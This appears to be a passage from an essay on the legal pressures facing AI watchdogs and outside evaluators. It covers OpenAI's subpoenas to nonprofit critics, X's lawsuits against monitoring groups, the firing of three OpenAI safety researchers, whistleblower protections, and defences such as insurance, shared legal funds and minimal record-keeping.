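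The rules written specifically for AI offer no close equivalent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models. Illinois's law also requires developers to "retain a third party" for their yearly audits. Both rules create work for evaluators that a developer brings in, but neither gives a university team or a small watchdog the right to apply for access on its own.

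An AI version of Article 40 would also have to make labs keep their old models available, as well as share data, because researchers could not otherwise check the labs' repairs.

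## Subpoenas, lawsuits and the loss of insurance and sources

Companies can also demand data from watchdogs. In the United States, either side in a civil lawsuit can require documents from outsiders through a third-party subpoena, which a lawyer can usually issue without a judge reading it first. A court can punish recipients for ignoring the subpoena, even though they are not accused of anything.

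A monitor who receives a subpoena for documents can hand them over, object in writing (usually within 14 days), or ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. If the monitor objects, the company has to go to court to get the documents. Objecting therefore costs less than a full legal fight, but the monitor still needs a lawyer and has to preserve anything that might be relevant.

### What OpenAI demanded from its critics

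Elon Musk sued OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

One was the Midas Project, which had just published *The OpenAI Files*. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man with legal papers knocked on the door of its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, on 19 August 2025. Johnston was away, and he received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the organisation and one for him personally. OpenAI asked who had funded the group, when, and how much they gave. It also asked for all the group's documents and messages about OpenAI's governance and structure, or possible changes to them.

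Johnston said he would not have minded being asked about Musk. The group's tax filing already showed that it took in less than $75,000 the year before, so any secret funding from Musk that year would have been small.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the subpoena, so readers can check Johnston's account of how broad the demand was. The summary in *OpenAI #15* by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, matches Johnston's description. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that Johnston later said OpenAI had asked about every former employee and congressional office the group had spoken to. That may be his reading of the broad wording, but a demand for all messages about OpenAI's structure would cover many of those conversations.

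OpenAI had a better reason to subpoena Encode, a campaign group with three staff, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the case. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the requests for documents about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were easy to answer because none existed. But OpenAI also demanded Encode's documents about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had helped to write. OpenAI could have learned from these how its opponents had lobbied for the law, but they seem unlikely to have proved anything about Musk.

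Kwon denied that OpenAI was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that it was standard for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena, as one did to Calvin. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, said the public should know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in rival companies.

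It is reasonable to ask who funds advocacy groups, since some hide their donors. Musk had also given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, another subpoena recipient. Some of OpenAI's other evidence was very weak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company suspected one group partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place. The firm's elderly owners had named it after the street's former name.

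Joshua Achiam, the head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

### What the courts did

In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Later that month a magistrate judge blocked further demands for information about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). As reported, neither decision settled what the Midas Project or Encode had to hand over.

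Johnston received legal advice that he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had not done so. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month. It had won the trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). It therefore has little obvious reason to pursue the documents now, unless an appeal revives the case.

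The subpoenas could still harm the groups that received them, even if they produced no documents. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For the Midas Project, 40 hours of legal work on its subpoenas at $500 an hour would have cost $20,000, more than a quarter of what the group took in during 2024. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay such bills.

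The subpoenas also threatened the Midas Project's sources. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the confidential conversations with its former employees that the group had drawn on, and private information about people who had signed the group's open letter to the company.

### The insurers' refusals

Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after receiving the subpoenas. He says every insurer turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field.

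The published subpoena shows how much OpenAI demanded, but the only evidence about the insurers is Johnston's own account. Field names no insurer and quotes no refusal letter. An insurer would plausibly avoid a tiny organisation caught up in a fight between two of the richest parties in technology, but some might have refused a one-person group that criticises powerful companies even without that fight. There is also no evidence that OpenAI wanted insurers to refuse.

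For other watchdogs, OpenAI's intent matters less than having the right insurance in advance. Johnston had no policy and looked for one only after the trouble had started. A watchdog should buy insurance before it publishes anything that might provoke a company, and should check that the policy pays for answering subpoenas. A policy that covers only lawsuits against the watchdog would not have paid Johnston's bills.

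### Winning in court with fewer staff

Grimmelmann compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised his social network, X. The lawsuits put more pressure on their targets than the subpoenas did, because X was suing the nonprofits directly.

In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X argued mainly that the centre had broken its terms of use by collecting posts automatically, and it wanted compensation for lost advertising. It did not sue for libel. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the centre for its speech. X appealed.

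Another target was Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the American media. It had reported that adverts on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas in November 2023, accusing the group of manipulating the site to produce those pairings. In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. By then Media Matters had laid off about a dozen people. Its president cited legal attacks on several fronts, but also rapid changes in the media.

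Media Matters did better against the FTC, which demanded documents from it in 2025. In the National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*, the group's president, Angelo Carusone, reports that a court blocked the demand that August after finding that the agency had probably acted in retaliation. The FTC later settled, withdrawing the demand and promising not to issue a similar one. Carusone calls this a total victory. Legally it was close to one, but Media Matters had spent months on the dispute that it could have spent monitoring the media.

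A lawsuit can help shut down a programme even if it fails in court. The World Federation of Advertisers ran a small programme called GARM, which helped companies keep their adverts away from harmful material. X sued the federation in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott, and GARM closed within days. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, because a congressional committee had also been attacking GARM. A court later dismissed the suit, but GARM remains closed under a settlement described in *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (Holt, 2026).

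A defendant, especially a small one, can therefore win a lawsuit and still be less able to do its work afterward. The hypothetical watchdog with three staff has $75,000 in the bank. If getting a lawsuit dismissed cost $300,000, the watchdog would run out of money long before a judge ruled in its favor. Even if the company then had to repay the full cost, the staff would already have found other jobs.

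### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A monitor can also lose its sources without receiving a subpoena, if they become afraid to talk to it. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September a news site, The Information, published design details of OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the leaker, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI called all three into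 separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

Some of this contact was clearly legitimate. Greenblatt was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and did not detail what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI had permitted him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. He and Korbak had both pressed OpenAI on this subject, and Korbak believes that is why he lost his job.

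OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers' public letter described, but did not say what. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, though using it was not the only reason for the firings. All three researchers deny sharing secrets, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

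Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so the public still does not know what the problem was.

OpenAI may have had good grounds, since somebody had apparently told a reporter about a valuable design and a company has to be able to investigate such a leak. But OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private, so outsiders cannot compare its account with the evidence.

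Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that employees have a similar problem, because a company that had punished its critics would have strong reasons to deny it. Employees could also remember an earlier case. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak, though he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

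CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has surveyed the staff, but the account is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. An employee who does not know exactly what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say nothing to METR.

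The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end outside scrutiny. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors. But one of them, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI in some conversations with staff, and a nervous employee is unlikely to be candid under that rule.

### Whom an employee may safely tell

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the government or inside their own company. California's SB 53, the most relevant to frontier labs, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because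 of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

An older California law protects employees in general, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. Much of what worries AI researchers is lawful. For example, a lab may be free to build a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

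Neither law lists journalists, the Midas Project or METR as recipients of protected disclosures. An engineer who sent the attorney general evidence of a catastrophic danger would have a good claim if her employer fired her for it. If she sent the same file to METR without permission, she would probably have no protection under SB 53, and her employer might sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

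European law gives workers more protection for going public. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a worker can go to the press or a civil society organisation, or otherwise go public, if she has already reported the problem to the authorities and they failed to act in time. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

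A private monitor can still help an American source by sending her to a lawyer first. Federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The lawyer can work out whether a regulator would accept the complaint. This is slower than talking to a reporter, but it leaves her much less exposed.

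Whistleblower laws also don't suit someone in Korbak's position, because he was not supposed to need protection for doing his job. A contract between the lab and the evaluator could help more, by listing what staff may discuss and on which apps, and forbidding the lab from punishing anyone who follows the list in good faith. Anthropic did part of this when it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models.

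### Which defences would have helped

Many American states have laws to deter strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which companies or individuals bring to silence critics. California's law lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out a weak case early, and if she wins, the plaintiff has to pay her legal fees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate won partly under this law. Media Matters could not count on similar protection, because the federal appeals court that covers Texas does not let defendants use that state's anti-SLAPP law in federal court. A company that can choose where to sue therefore has a reason to avoid California.

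Anti-SLAPP laws generally do not stop a third-party subpoena, because the company seeking it is not suing the recipient. The Midas Project's best defences were the rules against unduly burdensome demands and the First Amendment. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the civil rights group NAACP to reveal its members' names, because this would expose them to retaliation. A watchdog can make a similar argument about its donors and sources, but it needs a lawyer to do so.

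Watchdogs could pay into a shared legal fund. If 30 small groups each contributed $3,000 a year, the fund would collect $90,000. That would cover the $20,000 cost of answering one subpoena, but not the $140,000 cost of answering seven in the same few months. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven critics. An insurer owned by watchdogs would have the same weakness, although it would be less likely than a commercial insurer to reject a member because of alarming headlines. Either would need a large reserve from a foundation, or members that criticise different companies.

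A small watchdog can also work under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that takes in its donations, runs its accounts and usually charges a percentage. The sponsor may already have insurance and a lawyer, which would have helped Johnston a great deal. But it is legally responsible for the project, so it may tell the watchdog to drop a story that could endanger the sponsor's other projects. The sponsor's files might also name the watchdog's donors and sources, and a company can subpoena those files too.

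The easiest way for a watchdog to protect its sources is to record less about them. If it never records a source's name, it cannot be forced to produce a document containing it. It can delete old notes on a regular schedule, but once it expects a lawsuit or receives a subpoena, destroying relevant records could break the law. Many states also have shield laws that protect journalists' sources. A group that mixes reporting with campaigning, as the Midas Project does, might have to persuade a court that it qualifies for this protection.

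Disappearing messages fit this advice, and Korbak called them basic good practice in Silicon Valley. They would have helped if OpenAI had subpoenaed Greenblatt, but OpenAI cited their use against its own employees, who then had no record of what they had said. An employee who has the lab's permission to talk to an evaluator is probably safer on a channel both sides have approved, with a record she can use to defend herself. Someone speaking without permission needs a channel that keeps no record, on a phone and an account her employer has never had access to, and should contact the watchdog before anyone at the company starts looking for a leak.
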